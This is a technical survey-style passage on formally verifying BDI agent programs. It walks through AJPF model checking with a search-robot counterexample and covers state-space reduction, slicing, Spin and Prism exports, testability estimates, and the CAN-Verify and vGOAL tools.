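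Dennis explains in the manual that BDI languages generally contain no randomness of their own, so these choices come from two places. If several agents are ready to act, any of them may go next. The environment can also supply percepts or messages at random. An agent that runs alone and always receives the same percepts has only one possible run, and a single test would verify it. Programmers create random percepts with a special class that comes with AJPF, because Java's own random-number class would prevent users from replaying a run that the checker had recorded.

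JPF by itself looks only for deadlocks, failed assertions and unhandled exceptions, because its open-source version no longer supports LTL. AJPF therefore needed its own method for checking temporal formulas.

### From a formula to an automaton

The search robot provides an example. One would want it to report anyone it detects, which for square a gives this requirement:

φ = □(B(s, human(a)) ⇒ ◇B(s, found))

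Whenever the robot believes that there is a human on a, it must eventually believe that it has found somebody. To show that every run satisfies φ, the checker looks for a run that violates it. It therefore works with the negation:

¬φ = ◇(B(s, human(a)) ∧ □¬B(s, found))

This is true of a run in which the robot at some point believes there is a human on a, and from then on never believes it has found anybody.

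AJPF converts the negated formula into a Büchi automaton, which is a small graph that follows a run of the program one state at a time. Each automaton state has a condition that the current program state must meet. For ¬φ, three automaton states are enough:

| Automaton state | Condition on the program state | What can come next |
|---|---|---|
| q0 | none | q0 or q1 |
| q1 | the robot believes `human(a)` and does not believe `found` | q2 |
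| q2 (accepting) | the robot does not believe `found` | q2 |

The automaton can start in q0 or q1. It accepts a run if it can follow the run forever, meeting every condition, and pass through an accepting state infinitely often, which here means reaching q2 and staying there. When the robot detects a human on a, the automaton can remain in q0 or move to q1, which represents the hypothesis that `found` will never follow. If `found` does follow, q2's condition fails and that attempt to build a violation cannot continue.

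### Searching the program and the automaton together

The search robot's program has two squares, and its sensors report either a human or nothing on each. As in the check by Dennis and colleagues, each report is a random choice, so there may be a human on both squares. The table again combines several turns of the reasoning cycle into one state. I assume that the interpreter adds a new percept to the belief base before it selects the next plan. The last column is for a faulty version of the program, discussed below.

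| Program state | Beliefs that matter | Next state, correct program | Next state, faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| p0 | `at(a)` | p1 if the sensors report a human, p3 if not | the same |
| p1 | `at(a)`, `human(a)` | p2 | p3 |
| p2 | `at(a)`, `human(a)`, `found`, `leave` | p2 | never reached |
| p3 | `empty(a)`, `at(b)` | p4 if the sensors report a human, p5 if not | the same |
| p4 | `empty(a)`, `at(b)`, `human(b)`, `found`, `leave` | p4 | p4 |
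| p5 | `empty(a)`, `empty(b)`, `leave` | p5 | p5 |

The checker searches through pairs of a program state and an automaton state. For the correct program, the search goes as follows:

1. The search starts at (p0, q0). The pair (p0, q1) is impossible, because in p0 the robot does not believe that there is a human on a.
2. The checker takes the branch where the sensors report a human. The program moves to p1, which meets the conditions of both q0 and q1, so the checker has two pairs to follow.
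3. From (p1, q1) the automaton has to go to q2 while the program goes to p2. In p2 the robot believes `found`, so this is a dead end.
4. From (p1, q0) the search reaches (p2, q0), which leads only back to itself. This loop is harmless because q0 is not accepting.
5. The checker returns to p0 and takes the branch where the sensors report nothing. The robot never believes `human(a)` on this branch, so the automaton stays in q0 through p3, p4 and p5.

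The automaton accepts none of these runs, so none of them violates φ, and the requirement holds.

Suppose the programmer leaves the condition `~B human(S)` out of the guard of MOVE ON. In p1, both MOVE ON and HUMAN HERE then fit, and the interpreter applies MOVE ON because it comes first in the program. The robot marks a as empty and goes to b. Its sensors no longer report the human on a, so the interpreter removes that belief, and the program is in p3.

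This time the search can continue from (p1, q1) to (p3, q2), because the robot does not believe `found` in p3. The next percept splits the search again. If the sensors report a human on b, the robot adds `found`, and the path is a dead end. If they report nothing, the robot marks b as empty and leaves. The search is then at (p5, q2), which leads back to itself, and q2 is accepting. The checker has found a counterexample:

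(p0, q0), (p1, q1), (p3, q2), (p5, q2), (p5, q2), …

The robot detects a person on a, walks away, finds nothing on b and leaves. The faulty program would still pass the requirement from the first section, that the robot believes it may leave only if it believes that it has found the human or that the area is empty, because in p5 the robot wrongly believes that the area is empty.

The example also shows why the checker has to keep track of pairs. The faulty program can reach p3 whether or not the sensors reported a human on a, and the robot's data are the same in both cases. If the checker explored the branch without a human first and compared only the robot's data, it would treat the second visit to p3 as a repeat and miss the counterexample. The automaton state distinguishes the two visits, which are (p3, q0) and (p3, q2). In the version of AJPF that Bordini, Dennis and colleagues presented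 in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, the automaton runs inside JPF's virtual machine alongside the agents, so JPF can explore the combined states without handling their two parts separately.

The checker can often abandon a path early. If no automaton state fits the current program state, no later step on that path can violate the requirement. AJPF then logs "Always True from Now On" and backtracks.

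### A counterexample from AJPF

Dennis's manual contains a failed check with two agents. Agent ag1 starts out holding a block and ag2 a flag, and each puts its object down. If ag1 puts the block down before ag2 puts the flag down, ag2 picks up the block. The requirement is ◇B(ag2, hold(block)), which means that ag2 eventually believes it is holding the block. The automaton for its negation, □¬B(ag2, hold(block)), has only one state besides the start, which AJPF numbers 2. The condition on state 2 is that ag2 does not believe it is holding the block.

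AJPF prints a counterexample as a list of triples, each containing a program state, an automaton state and a count of the "until" formulas passed so far. The count is rarely useful for debugging. Here program states 0 to 6 each appear with automaton state 2. The user interprets these numbers by comparing them with a log of what the agents did. On this path, ag2 puts down the flag first, and ag1 puts down the block several states later. The requirement fails because the block is put down too late for ag2 to pick it up.

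AJPF can also record the choices that led to each point of the search, as a list of numbers such as 0, 0, 1. The user can paste the list into a file and run the program outside the checker with the same choices. The user can then watch the faulty run and examine it with other tools.

### Keeping the number of states down

JPF works at a much finer level of detail than checking an agent requires. Applying a single rule of the interpreter takes many Java instructions, and if JPF backtracked to points between them, it would explore differences unrelated to the agent's decisions. AJPF therefore restricts what counts as a state.

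AJPF checks the requirement only at the end of a reasoning cycle. An interpreter may apply several rules in a cycle, and between rules the agent's data are only partly updated. Each check can also split the search, as in p1, where the automaton had two ways to continue, so checking less often leads to fewer branches. Bordini and colleagues warn that users must therefore avoid requirements that depend on changes within a cycle.

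AJPF has a coarser setting that adds a new state only where JPF's own search branches. For the search robot, this would be only where the sensors may report either a human or nothing. Dennis points out that such a search can miss states that matter, especially for the operator ID, which is true while a step is waiting in an intention. The robot plans the move to b and carries it out between two sensor reports, so a check of ◇ID(s, move_to(b)) could fail even though the robot did plan the move. A safety requirement could also pass when the program violates it between reports. By default, the 2024 version of AJPF adds a state each time the agent advances its reasoning cycle.

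Atomic sections are stretches of code within which JPF cannot backtrack, so each counts as a single step. AJPF uses them where the order of events inside the code makes no difference to the agents. One example is the code that sets up the agents, which JPF would otherwise rerun repeatedly as it backtracks. Making this code atomic cut typical verification times by 30 to 40 per cent.

Atomic sections within the reasoning cycle reduce the number of states even more. When Bordini and colleagues checked that a single agent eventually picks up an object, plain JPF visited 11,080 states, while AJPF, with its optimised classes, visited 11. They attribute the difference largely to atomic sections. Even this small system runs the agent and its environment in separate threads, and plain JPF tries many ways of interleaving their instructions.

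JPF compares each state it reaches with those it has already visited, which is called state matching, and backtracks if it finds a match. This only works if states that are the same for the agent also match in JPF. For example, the faulty search robot from the first section went back and forth between two squares for ever. If the interpreter kept a count of its reasoning cycles, every state would have a different count, so JPF would never detect the loop and the search would not end.

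Programmers can tag data with the annotation `@FilterField` to make JPF ignore them when it compares states. The AIL classes tag counters and statistics this way. If someone tagged data that influence the agent's decisions, JPF would treat different states as equal and skip part of the search.

The AIL normally keeps a copy of every message an agent has sent, so two otherwise identical states can differ in their old messages. The manual describes a setting that turns this off, which is safe if the agent does not need to know what it has sent. The manual also advises against using one of the AIL's schedulers for verification, because it contains a counter.

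### Agents in different languages

The controller only needs to be able to run an agent through one reasoning cycle and query whether the agent believes, wants or intends something. It does not depend on how the agent implements these operations, so a single check can include agents written in different languages.

Dennis and colleagues tried this with three languages. They had already written an interpreter for Gwendolen while developing the AIL. An interpreter for SAAPL, the Simple Abstract Agent Programming Language, took about a week to write and debug, and one for GOAL took about two weeks. These times come from the AIL's designers, so a newcomer would probably need longer. Dennis and colleagues then built a scenario in which Gwendolen, GOAL and SAAPL agents worked together, and verified it in AJPF.

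GOAL needed more adaptation because its programs consist mainly of conditional actions of the form φ ▷ do(a), which allow the agent to do a whenever φ is true of its beliefs and goals. Conditional actions have no equivalent of a plan's trigger. Dennis and colleagues represented each one as an AIL plan that reacts to the agent's current state, with φ as its guard. They wrote new rules for selecting an action and used existing AIL rules to carry out its effects.

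The model checker can also be used with a language that has no AIL interpreter. To use it with JACK, a framework for programming BDI agents in Java, someone would have to define what counts as one reasoning step and what it means for an agent to believe or want something. But JACK's code has no atomic sections or tags for state matching, so Dennis and colleagues expect that a full check might be impossible in practice even for small programs.

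All the agents in a check must be part of a single Java program on one machine. If the real agents will run on several machines, the user has to model the effects, such as delayed messages, in the environment.

### Does the interpreter follow the language's definition?

The published definition of a language like GOAL is a set of mathematical rules for how an agent's beliefs and goals change at each step. An AIL interpreter is a set of Java classes meant to implement those rules. Dennis and colleagues did not prove that the classes do so; they regarded verifying the Java code as a major task in its own right, outside the scope of their work.

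The AIL implementation of GOAL has a further gap, because it uses a variant of the published rules with its own representation of the agent's basic actions. The implementers had not proved that the two sets of rules allow the same behaviour either, although they believed that the proofs would not be insurmountable. The AIL version does differ in practice from other versions of GOAL, and Dennis's manual has a chapter on how it differs from the one in a 2014 guide to the language.

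How much this matters depends on whether the agent will run on the same interpreter that was checked. AJPF executes the interpreter's own code, so a successful check covers the program together with any mistakes in that interpreter. If the agent runs on a different GOAL interpreter, the result holds only if the two behave alike in every way that affects the requirement. Even a small difference could change the result. The faulty search robot walks away from a human only because its interpreter applies the first plan that fits. An interpreter that applied the last one would choose HUMAN HERE in p1, and the same program would satisfy φ.

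In *Verifying heterogeneous multi-agent programs*, Doan, Yuan and colleagues address part of this problem by translating agents from different languages into a common one, meta-APL, in which a program can also specify how the agent chooses among its plans. They verify the result with Maude, a tool that executes systems defined by rewriting rules. They proved that their translations are correct for two BDI languages, 3APL and Jason, an extended version of AgentSpeak. Dennis and colleagues have no corresponding proof for their version of GOAL.

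## How large an agent program can be checked?

Running the agent's own interpreter inside a model checker takes far longer than checking a translation of the program. Three tools can be compared on one property of the cleaning robots, Requirement 4, which is that r1 at some point intends to resume its search and believes that it is searching. Bordini and colleagues published times for Spin and for their Java translation in 2006. Dennis and colleagues rewrote the robots' program in Gwendolen and published a time for AJPF in 2011.

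| Tool | States | Time | States per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin (2006) | 333,413 | 66 seconds | about 5,000 |
| JPF on the Java translation (2006) | 236,946 | 18 hours 49 minutes | 3.5 |
| AJPF (2011) | 23,655 | 9 hours | 0.7 |

The runs were years apart, on different machines and different versions of JPF, so AJPF may explain little of the halving in time between the second and third rows. Dennis and colleagues concluded only that a checker for many languages is unlikely to be slower than one built for AgentSpeak alone, and that Spin was still far more efficient than either.

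Most of the checking time came from the random placement of the garbage. When Bordini and colleagues fixed the two pieces at (1,1) and (3,3) and left the robots' plans unchanged, JPF took 77 seconds instead of almost 19 hours, and Spin took 5 seconds instead of 66.

AJPF visits few states because it ignores the intermediate steps of the reasoning cycle, but JPF still executes every Java instruction in those steps on its own slow virtual machine. For the cleaning robots, this took about 1.4 seconds per state. Spin instead generates and compiles a C program for each model, so a step takes very little time.

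Dennis and colleagues tried running one frequent operation, matching variables in plans, on the computer's ordinary Java virtual machine, but the results were inconclusive. They doubt that AJPF's generality is the main problem, citing a 2010 comparison by Jongmans and others that found similar delays in every checker for the language GOAL built on an existing model checker. Time was a tighter limit than memory, since even their slow examples had fewer than 500,000 states.

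### The effect of the property and of extra agents

The number of states depends on the requirement as well as the program. Dennis and colleagues measured this on a contract net, in which a manager agent finds other agents to carry out its tasks. In their simple version, the manager asks the agents in turn, an agent volunteers if it can do the task, and the manager accepts the first offer. The table gives the 2011 results for three agents and one task g, with ag1 as the manager.

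| Requirement | In words | States |
|---|---|---|
| ◇(G(ag2, g) ∨ G(ag3, g)) | ag2 or ag3 eventually has the goal g | 79 |
| ◇(I(ag2, g) ∨ I(ag3, g)) | ag2 or ag3 eventually intends g | 79 |
| ◇P(g) | g eventually becomes true in the environment | 106 |
| ◇B(ag1, g) | the manager eventually believes g | 152 |
| □(G(ag2, g) ⇒ ◇A(ag2, g)) | whenever ag2 has the goal g, it eventually performs g | 281 |
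| □(G(ag3, respond(g, ag1)) ⇒ ◇(B(ag2, award(g)) ∨ A(ag3, a))) | whenever ag3 has the goal of responding to the manager, ag2 eventually believes it has won the task or ag3 eventually performs the action a | 294 |

Each of the first four requirements is that something eventually happens, so the checker can abandon a path as soon as it does. The order of the counts fits this, because an agent has to adopt the goal before it can achieve it, and the manager learns of the success last. The last two requirements begin with "always", so the checker has to continue in case the condition arises again. Replacing "has the goal" with "intends" made no difference. Dennis and colleagues had expected this, because AJPF treats both as yes-or-no tests, and the temporal operators mostly determine how much work the checker does.

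They then added agents to the contract net, up to six, and to an auction in which an auctioneer awards an item to the highest bidder. In both cases the number of states grew exponentially and the checking time rose steeply, because several agents can be ready to act at once and the checker has to try them in different orders. Faster computers help only a little. If each extra agent doubles the number of states, a computer twice as fast can handle one more agent in the same time.

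Small systems can still have properties worth checking. In one version of the auction, three agents can afford bids of 100, 150 and 200, so the third should win unless the first two pool their money and bid 250. Dennis and colleagues verified that the agent that proposes such a coalition goes on to win.

### Slicing away irrelevant plans

One way to reduce the number of states is to remove the parts of the program that cannot affect the requirement, which is called slicing. Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2009), in *Property-based slicing for agent verification*, applied it to AgentSpeak. Their method has three stages:

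1. Build a graph of the program. It links each plan's guard to the steps in the plan's body, each step that sets a goal to the plans for that goal, and each step that changes a belief to the guards that test that belief.
2. Mark every plan from which a path leads to something in the requirement. If the requirement mentions the belief p, for example, the path must lead to a step that adds or removes p.
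3. Delete the unmarked plans and check what remains.

Slicing cut the checking time for one requirement by 61 per cent, according to *Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification* (Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher, 2019). The paper presents a more precise slicing method for Gwendolen. The original method uses a graph that does not record the order of steps, so it treats a step as relevant even if it can only happen too late to matter. It also keeps or deletes each plan as a whole. The new method follows the order of execution and can remove single steps from a plan.

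Winikoff and colleagues tried both methods on a cruise control program with nine plans. The requirement was that the car accelerates only when it believes this is safe. The full program took 12.4 seconds to check. The old method cut the program to three plans, which took 5.1 seconds to check, and the new one cut it to six, which took 5.3 seconds.

The old method was slightly faster here, but it deleted plans that the program needs. Three of the original plans make the car wait when it is unsafe to accelerate, or when the driver is accelerating or braking. Without them, the agent has a goal but no applicable plan in those situations, and Gwendolen's interpreter loops without reading the sensors. The sliced program gets stuck where the original would wait and then continue, so a checker could miss a later violation. The new method keeps the three plans but empties their bodies, which is enough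 to prevent the loop.

The second test was a program of 35 plans for arranging a group of satellites. Both methods reduced it to 24 plans, but the old method saved no time. The new one also removed steps inside the remaining plans, which reduced the number of states from 117,554 to 67,670 and the time from about 38 minutes to about 27.

Winikoff and colleagues timed the new method on only these two programs, and they did part of the slicing by hand. They had not yet proved that checking a sliced program always gives the same verdict as checking the full one. The method also assumes that the environment's behaviour does not depend on how many actions the agent has taken. If a battery ran flat after ten actions, for example, deleting an action as irrelevant would change what happens later.

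### Building the model once and checking it elsewhere

Engineers usually check a program against several requirements, and AJPF executes the whole program again for each one. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2018) changed AJPF so that it can execute the program once and save the result for a faster checker.

During a search, AJPF builds a graph of numbered states. Each state's label records which of the tests in the requirement are true there, such as whether agent ag1 believes `bad`. In the two-stage method, AJPF writes this graph out in Promela for Spin instead of searching it itself. Each state becomes a few lines that set the truth values and jump to a possible next state. The file contains no plans or intentions, so Spin does very little computation at each step.

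They tested the method on an agent that leads a formation of four satellites. The leader assigns each satellite a position and waits for replies, which may arrive in any combination. The simplest requirement was that the leader never believes `bad`. The next four made this depend on conditions about the satellites, each adding one more satellite to the list. The condition for each satellite was that whenever the leader has told it its position, the leader eventually believes the satellite is holding that position. The sixth requirement added a condition about the shape of the formation. The paper appeared in 2018, but the tests used a version of Spin from October 2012.

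| Requirement | AJPF alone | AJPF builds the graph | Spin checks it | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s | 11 min 21 s |
| 2 | 13 min 9 s | 13 min 4 s | 5 s | 13 min 9 s |
| 3 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s | 15 min 37 s |
| 4 | 18 min 19 s | 18 min 18 s | 11 s | 18 min 29 s |
| 5 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s | 22 min 10 s |
| 6 | failed | 22 min 3 s | 24 s | 22 min 27 s |

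The two-stage method saves no time when checking a single requirement, because AJPF still has to execute the program, which is almost all the work. *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster, 2013) states in its abstract that the method improves efficiency, but the 2018 version says only that it "potentially improves" it. Building the graph took longer for the later requirements because AJPF had more beliefs to track in every state.

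The saving comes from reusing the graph. Checking the first five requirements separately in AJPF took about 80 minutes in total. The graph for the sixth requirement records every belief that the other five mention, so Spin could use it for all six. If Spin's times stayed roughly the same, checking all six this way would take about 23 minutes. This is an estimate from Dennis and colleagues' table, as they did not report such a run.

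Spin also handled the sixth requirement. AJPF had run out of memory for nested calls while converting that formula into an automaton, before the search started. For the Spin runs, Dennis and colleagues converted the formulas with a separate tool, LTL3BA, which is more efficient than Spin's built-in converter. They also trust Spin's checking of temporal formulas, which has been developed for many years, more than their own.

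The two-stage method also has disadvantages. AJPF can no longer stop as soon as an "eventually" requirement comes true, because other requirements may depend on the rest of the graph. Slicing is hard to combine with the method because each slice is tailored to a single requirement. In regulated industries such as aviation, a developer might also have to show that two tools are reliable instead of one.

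### Asking how likely a failure is

The same method can supply models to Prism, a checker that calculates probabilities. AJPF normally tries every possible sensor reading without recording how likely each one is. Dennis and colleagues added a Java class in which whoever programs the environment lists the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The program picks one outcome at random when it runs outside the checker, but during checking AJPF tries them all and labels each branch of the graph with its probability.

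One example is an unmanned aircraft whose sensor detects an approaching aircraft 90 per cent of the time. AJPF alone could verify that if the aircraft believes a collision is coming, it eventually takes evasive action. This holds even when the sensor fails, because the aircraft then never forms the belief. Prism could calculate something more useful, the probability that the aircraft evades a collision that really is coming. This was 0.9, as expected from the sensor's detection rate, both for this program and for a larger one with 22 plans, in which the aircraft first obtains clearance from an air traffic control agent. These results mainly confirm that the translation works, since the probability can be worked out by hand.

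Here, too, executing the program took most of the time. For the largest version, with 408 states, AJPF needed 19 seconds and Prism 1.3 seconds. AJPF's time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states.

### How many tests would it take instead?

When model checking a program takes too long, developers can instead run it many times and look for errors. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) calculated how many tests this would require by counting the paths through a program, meaning the sequences of actions that an agent might carry out, including failed ones. They counted paths because an agent's past can affect what it does next, so a plan that works at the start of a run may not work after another plan has failed.

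Their calculation uses a simplified program in which every goal has j applicable plans and every plan above the lowest level has k subgoals. With d levels of goals and no failures, the number of successful paths is

j^((kᵈ − 1)/(k − 1)), for k greater than 1.

This is because the agent chooses one of j plans for a goal, which multiplies the count by j, and then has to achieve all k subgoals, which raises the count for one subgoal to the power k. With j = k = 2 and three levels, the count is 2⁷, or 128.

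In many BDI languages, an agent whose plan fails tries another plan for the same goal. Suppose a goal has two plans, each with a single action, a or b. If the agent gives up after a failure, it can succeed in two ways, by doing a or by doing b. If it tries the other plan, it can also succeed by failing at a and then doing b, or by failing at b and then doing a, for a total of four ways. At higher levels these extra possibilities multiply. The table gives the number of successful paths for j = k = 2, with one action before, between and after the subgoals of each plan.

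| Levels of goals | Plans | Actions in the program | Without retrying | With retrying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 14 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 42 | 62 | 128 | about 6 trillion |

The three-level program has a further 18 trillion paths on which the agent fails to achieve its goal. Winikoff and Cranefield had expected agent programs to have many paths, but they were surprised by how many retrying added.

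Retrying also makes the agent much more reliable. Suppose a program has four levels, three plans per goal and three subgoals per plan, and each action fails 5 per cent of the time. The agent then misses its main goal in 98 per cent of runs if it never retries, and in less than 1 per cent if it does. Most of the extra paths are unlikely because they involve several failures. In the two-level program, only 426 of the 2,946 successful and unsuccessful paths contain two failures or fewer. A tester could check only these, but would not learn how the agent behaves after three or more failures.

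Covering every path is a very demanding standard. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) repeats the analysis for branch coverage, a weaker standard that requires the tests together to take every branch of the program at least once. The three-level program then needs 141 tests, and the most demanding of the paper's four examples, which has 471 plans, needs 10,777. These numbers are feasible, but Winikoff notes that testers generally regard branch coverage as a minimum.

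The search robot shows what this minimum can miss. In the faulty version from the previous section, the robot detects a human on square a and walks on without reporting it. Suppose a tester runs it twice, once with humans on both squares and once with no humans. Together the two runs use all five plans and include both sensor results on each square. In the first run, the robot ignores the human on a but reports the one on b, so it satisfies the requirement that it eventually reports finding somebody. In the second run, there is nobody to report. The fault appears only when there is a human on a and nobody on b.

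Winikoff and Cranefield found that agent programs have far more paths than ordinary procedural programs of the same size. The difference is smaller in the number of tests needed for branch coverage. Winikoff compared his four example agent programs with procedural programs in which one statement in a hundred handles an error, a proportion based on studies of real software. The agent program needed more tests in three cases. In the smallest, for example, it needed 141 tests and the procedural program needed 122. In the fourth case, the agent program needed only 1,585 tests, while the procedural program needed 6,940.

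A model checker stops following a path when it reaches a state it has already visited, so it does not have to follow trillions of paths separately. If an agent fails with one plan and then succeeds with another, and nothing in its data or environment records the failure, it ends in the same state as if it had chosen the second plan first. The satellite program that Winikoff and colleagues sliced had 35 plans, and AJPF could check it by visiting 117,554 states. That is not many fewer plans than the three-level program had, but the comparison is rough because the two programs have different structures. If an agent does record its failures, the states remain distinct and the checker loses much of this advantage.

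## What do other checking methods add?

AJPF checks the code that the agent will later run. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives this as the benefit of writing a robot's decisions in Gwendolen. But AJPF is slow, and its results cover only the choices that one interpreter makes. On its own, it also cannot calculate how likely an agent is to succeed or what the agent could achieve with different plans. Other methods address these limits, usually with trade-offs.

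### A checker built on the agent's own interpreter

*Model checking agent programs by using the program interpreter* (Jongmans, Hindriks and Van Riemsdijk, 2010) presents a checker for GOAL that uses the GOAL interpreter itself to work out which states can follow the current one. This avoids the modified Java virtual machine that makes AJPF slow. Code built on top of the interpreter records visited states and follows the Büchi automaton for the requirement.

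This was significantly faster than checking with Maude or with the AIL and JPF, even though it used no technique for reducing the number of states. However, Yang and Holvoet (2024) point out in *Model Checking of vGOAL* that the comparison involved only a single agent that stacks blocks and whose actions always have the same result. Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2012), in *State Space Reduction for Model Checking Agent Programs*, later added slicing and partial order reduction. Partial order reduction lets the checker try only one order for steps whose order makes no difference to the requirement.

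### Choices that the interpreter never makes

The rules that define a BDI language, called its semantics, usually let an agent use any plan that fits, but an interpreter has to pick one. Gwendolen's picks the first. *CAN-Verify* (Xu, Archibald and Sevegnani, 2025) therefore distinguishes verifying an implementation, as AJPF does, from verifying the semantics.

Two of the search robot's plans show how the verdicts can differ. HUMAN HERE now comes first, and the programmer has again left the condition `~B human(S)` out of MOVE ON:

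```
// HUMAN HERE
+!leave : { B at(S), B human(S) } <- +found;
// MOVE ON
+!leave : { B at(S), B unchecked(T) }
          <- +empty(S), -at(S), +at(T), move_to(T);
```

The rest of the program is unchanged. The requirement is still that if the robot believes there is a human on square a, it eventually believes that it has found somebody. When the robot detects a human on a, both plans apply.

| What the checker explores | Plan used on square a | Verdict |
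|---|---|---|
| Gwendolen's choice | always HUMAN HERE, which adds `found` | the requirement holds |
| every choice the semantics permit | HUMAN HERE in some runs, MOVE ON in others | the requirement fails, because after MOVE ON the robot may find nobody on b and leave |

Both verdicts are correct. A robot that runs on Gwendolen will never walk away from the human, so for that robot the second verdict is a false alarm. But this depends on the order of two plans, and another programmer could swap them without realising that the order matters.

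If the requirement holds for every permitted choice, it holds on any interpreter that follows the language's rules, because the checker has covered every run the interpreter can produce. This does not apply to a requirement that the agent *can* succeed in at least one run, because the interpreter may never make the choices that lead to that run.

### Checking every choice in CAN

The Conceptual Agent Notation (CAN) is a BDI language that extends AgentSpeak. A CAN agent can work on two tasks at once, interleaving their steps in any order, and can try another plan if one fails. Researchers at the University of Glasgow expressed the semantics of CAN in bigraphs, a kind of graph devised by the computer scientist Robin Milner. The nodes of a bigraph can contain other nodes and be linked to each other. The encoding represents a step of the agent by applying a "reaction rule", which replaces one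 part of a bigraph with another.

Xu, Rivoalen and colleagues, in *CAN-verify*, describe a tool that uses this encoding in five steps:

1. The tool translates the CAN program into a bigraph and reports mistakes, such as an event for which there is no plan.
2. It turns each belief in the requirement into a pattern. A state has the corresponding label if its bigraph contains the pattern.
3. A program called BigraphER applies the reaction rules in every possible way and builds a graph of all the states it reaches.
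4. The tool translates the requirement into computation tree logic (CTL). In CTL, a formula specifies whether it is about all executions (A) or at least one (E). G stands for "always" and F for "eventually".
5. Prism checks the formula on the graph.

Users can write properties in English with a fixed wording, such as "In all possible executions, eventually the belief at_work holds", so they don't have to know CTL.

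Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, had already used bigraphs and Prism to check a drone that retrieves objects. Three of the drone's plans follow different flight paths. A fourth returns it to base if a sensor fails, and a fifth lands and parks it if the engine fails. CAN normally discards a finished intention without recording whether it succeeded, so a person working with the drone could not tell. Archibald and colleagues therefore gave each event a status, which is pending, active, success or failure. One requirement was that if the drone completes its intention, the status of the event eventually becomes "success" and not "failure":

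AG(completed ⇒ AF(success ∧ ¬failure))

The graph had 44 states and 44 transitions, and the requirement held. The formula printed in the paper has no "always", so read literally it concerns only the initial state. The drone has not completed anything at that point, so the formula would be true whatever the drone did later. The explanation in words makes the intended meaning clear.

Xu and colleagues show why the order of steps matters with the example of a drone that analyses dust and takes photographs at the same time. Both tasks need working memory and storage. Their tool found that the mission does not always succeed. If the dust task takes the memory and the photo task takes the storage, neither can finish, because each needs what the other is holding. When the programmer made the drone do one task after the other, the mission always succeeded. An interpreter that completed one task before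 starting the next would never have revealed the fault.

The number of choices also limits the method. For a robot patrolling a building, the time to build the graph grew exponentially with the number of floors, from a couple of seconds to a couple of hours at about 20 floors.

### Translating vGOAL programs

vGOAL is a language based on GOAL and designed for automatic verification. Yang and Holvoet wrote a translator that turns a vGOAL program into a graph for existing model checkers. It works as follows:

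1. The initial state contains each agent's beliefs and the first goal on its list. Goals further down the list are not part of the state.
2. For each new state, the translator uses vGOAL's own decision procedure to find the actions open to each agent and their possible results. It combines the agents' results in every possible way to get the next states.
3. If the same beliefs and current goals come up again, the translator reuses the earlier results and only updates which goal comes next.
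4. The process ends when the translator has followed every execution to a state in which no agent has any goals left.
5. The translator writes the graph out for NuSMV, which checks CTL formulas. It can also attach a probability to each action and write the graph out for Storm, a checker similar to Prism.

Yang and Holvoet tested this on three warehouse robots that carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to a drop-off point. They checked two properties. The first, AG safety, means that the robots' battery levels and locations are safe in every state of every execution. The second is that the robots can complete their deliveries without an error. The table gives the results for robots that between them use both pick-up stations.

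| Deliveries per robot | States | Time to build the graph | Time for NuSMV to check both properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,338 | 3 min 33 s | 5 s |
| 2 | 22,572 | 1 h 45 min | 3 min 45 s |
| 3 | 45,743 | 6 h 57 min | 24 min |

As with AJPF's two-stage method, building the graph takes most of the time. Yang and Holvoet also propose a quicker way to look for errors, by checking each robot alone and then all three robots with one delivery each, in every combination. For the largest case, these 11 small checks took about 25 minutes in total. An error in any of them proves that the program is faulty, but the full program may still contain an error even if every small check passes.

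Yang and Holvoet also gave a proof that the graph is equivalent to the semantics of vGOAL. However, their 2025 paper, *Bridging the Semantic Gap in vGOAL for Verifiable Autonomous Decision-Making*, reported that the interpreter that controls the robots did not behave like the graph. The interpreter made new decisions as soon as one robot finished its action, whereas the translator assumed that all the robots finish before any new decisions are made.

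They illustrate the problem with two robots heading to the same location. Whichever robot asks for access first gets it, and Robot 1 has priority if both ask at once. In the graph, both robots always finish their previous moves at the same time, so Robot 1 always goes first. In the warehouse, Robot 2 may arrive earlier and go first. A checker could therefore confirm that Robot 1 always has access first, even though the real robots could violate this.

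Yang and Holvoet solved the problem by changing the interpreter so that it waits for every robot to finish. Changing the graph instead would have increased the number of states exponentially. To reduce the waiting, they divided long journeys into short ones. In a test with three robots, this cut the time spent on moves from 26 units to 17, but increased the number of states from 1,186 to 2,635 and the checking time from 41 seconds to 219.

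### Rewriting and proof

Maude, the rewriting tool mentioned earlier, can also check LTL formulas against a language's semantics. A meta-APL program includes the agent's rule for choosing plans, such as "take the first plan that fits", so an engineer can read the rule, replace it and repeat the check. In the AIL, the equivalent rule is Java code inside the interpreter.

Isabelle/HOL is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Xu and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which Alexander Jensen used it to verify GOAL agents. Checking every step makes the conclusions very reliable, but as with other theorem proving, a person has to guide the proof.

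### How likely is the agent to succeed?

If a robot's gripper sometimes fails, a requirement that the robot always succeeds will be false, however good the program is. Knowing how often the robot succeeds is more useful. AJPF can export a graph with probabilities to Prism, but the graph contains only the choices that the interpreter makes. Archibald, Calder and colleagues added probabilities to CAN in *Probabilistic BDI Agents*, but they too had to specify in advance how the agent would choose between plans and intentions.

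Archibald, Calder and colleagues left these choices open in *Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*. They translated CAN into a Markov decision process, a graph in which the agent chooses an option and chance then determines the result. The graph has a separate branch for each option CAN allows, such as selecting plan 1 or plan 2. An action that can succeed or fail leads to several states, each with its own probability. Prism can then calculate the lowest and highest probability of success over all possible ways of making the choices.

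In one example, a robot has to wrap two products and move them to storage before they decay. Wrapping and moving each fail 30 per cent of the time with a cheap bag and 10 per cent of the time with an expensive one.

| Result for storing both products successfully | Probability |
|---|---|
| lowest, with the worst choices | 0 |
| highest, with the best choices | 0.6561 |
| highest with at least one cheap bag | 0.3969 |
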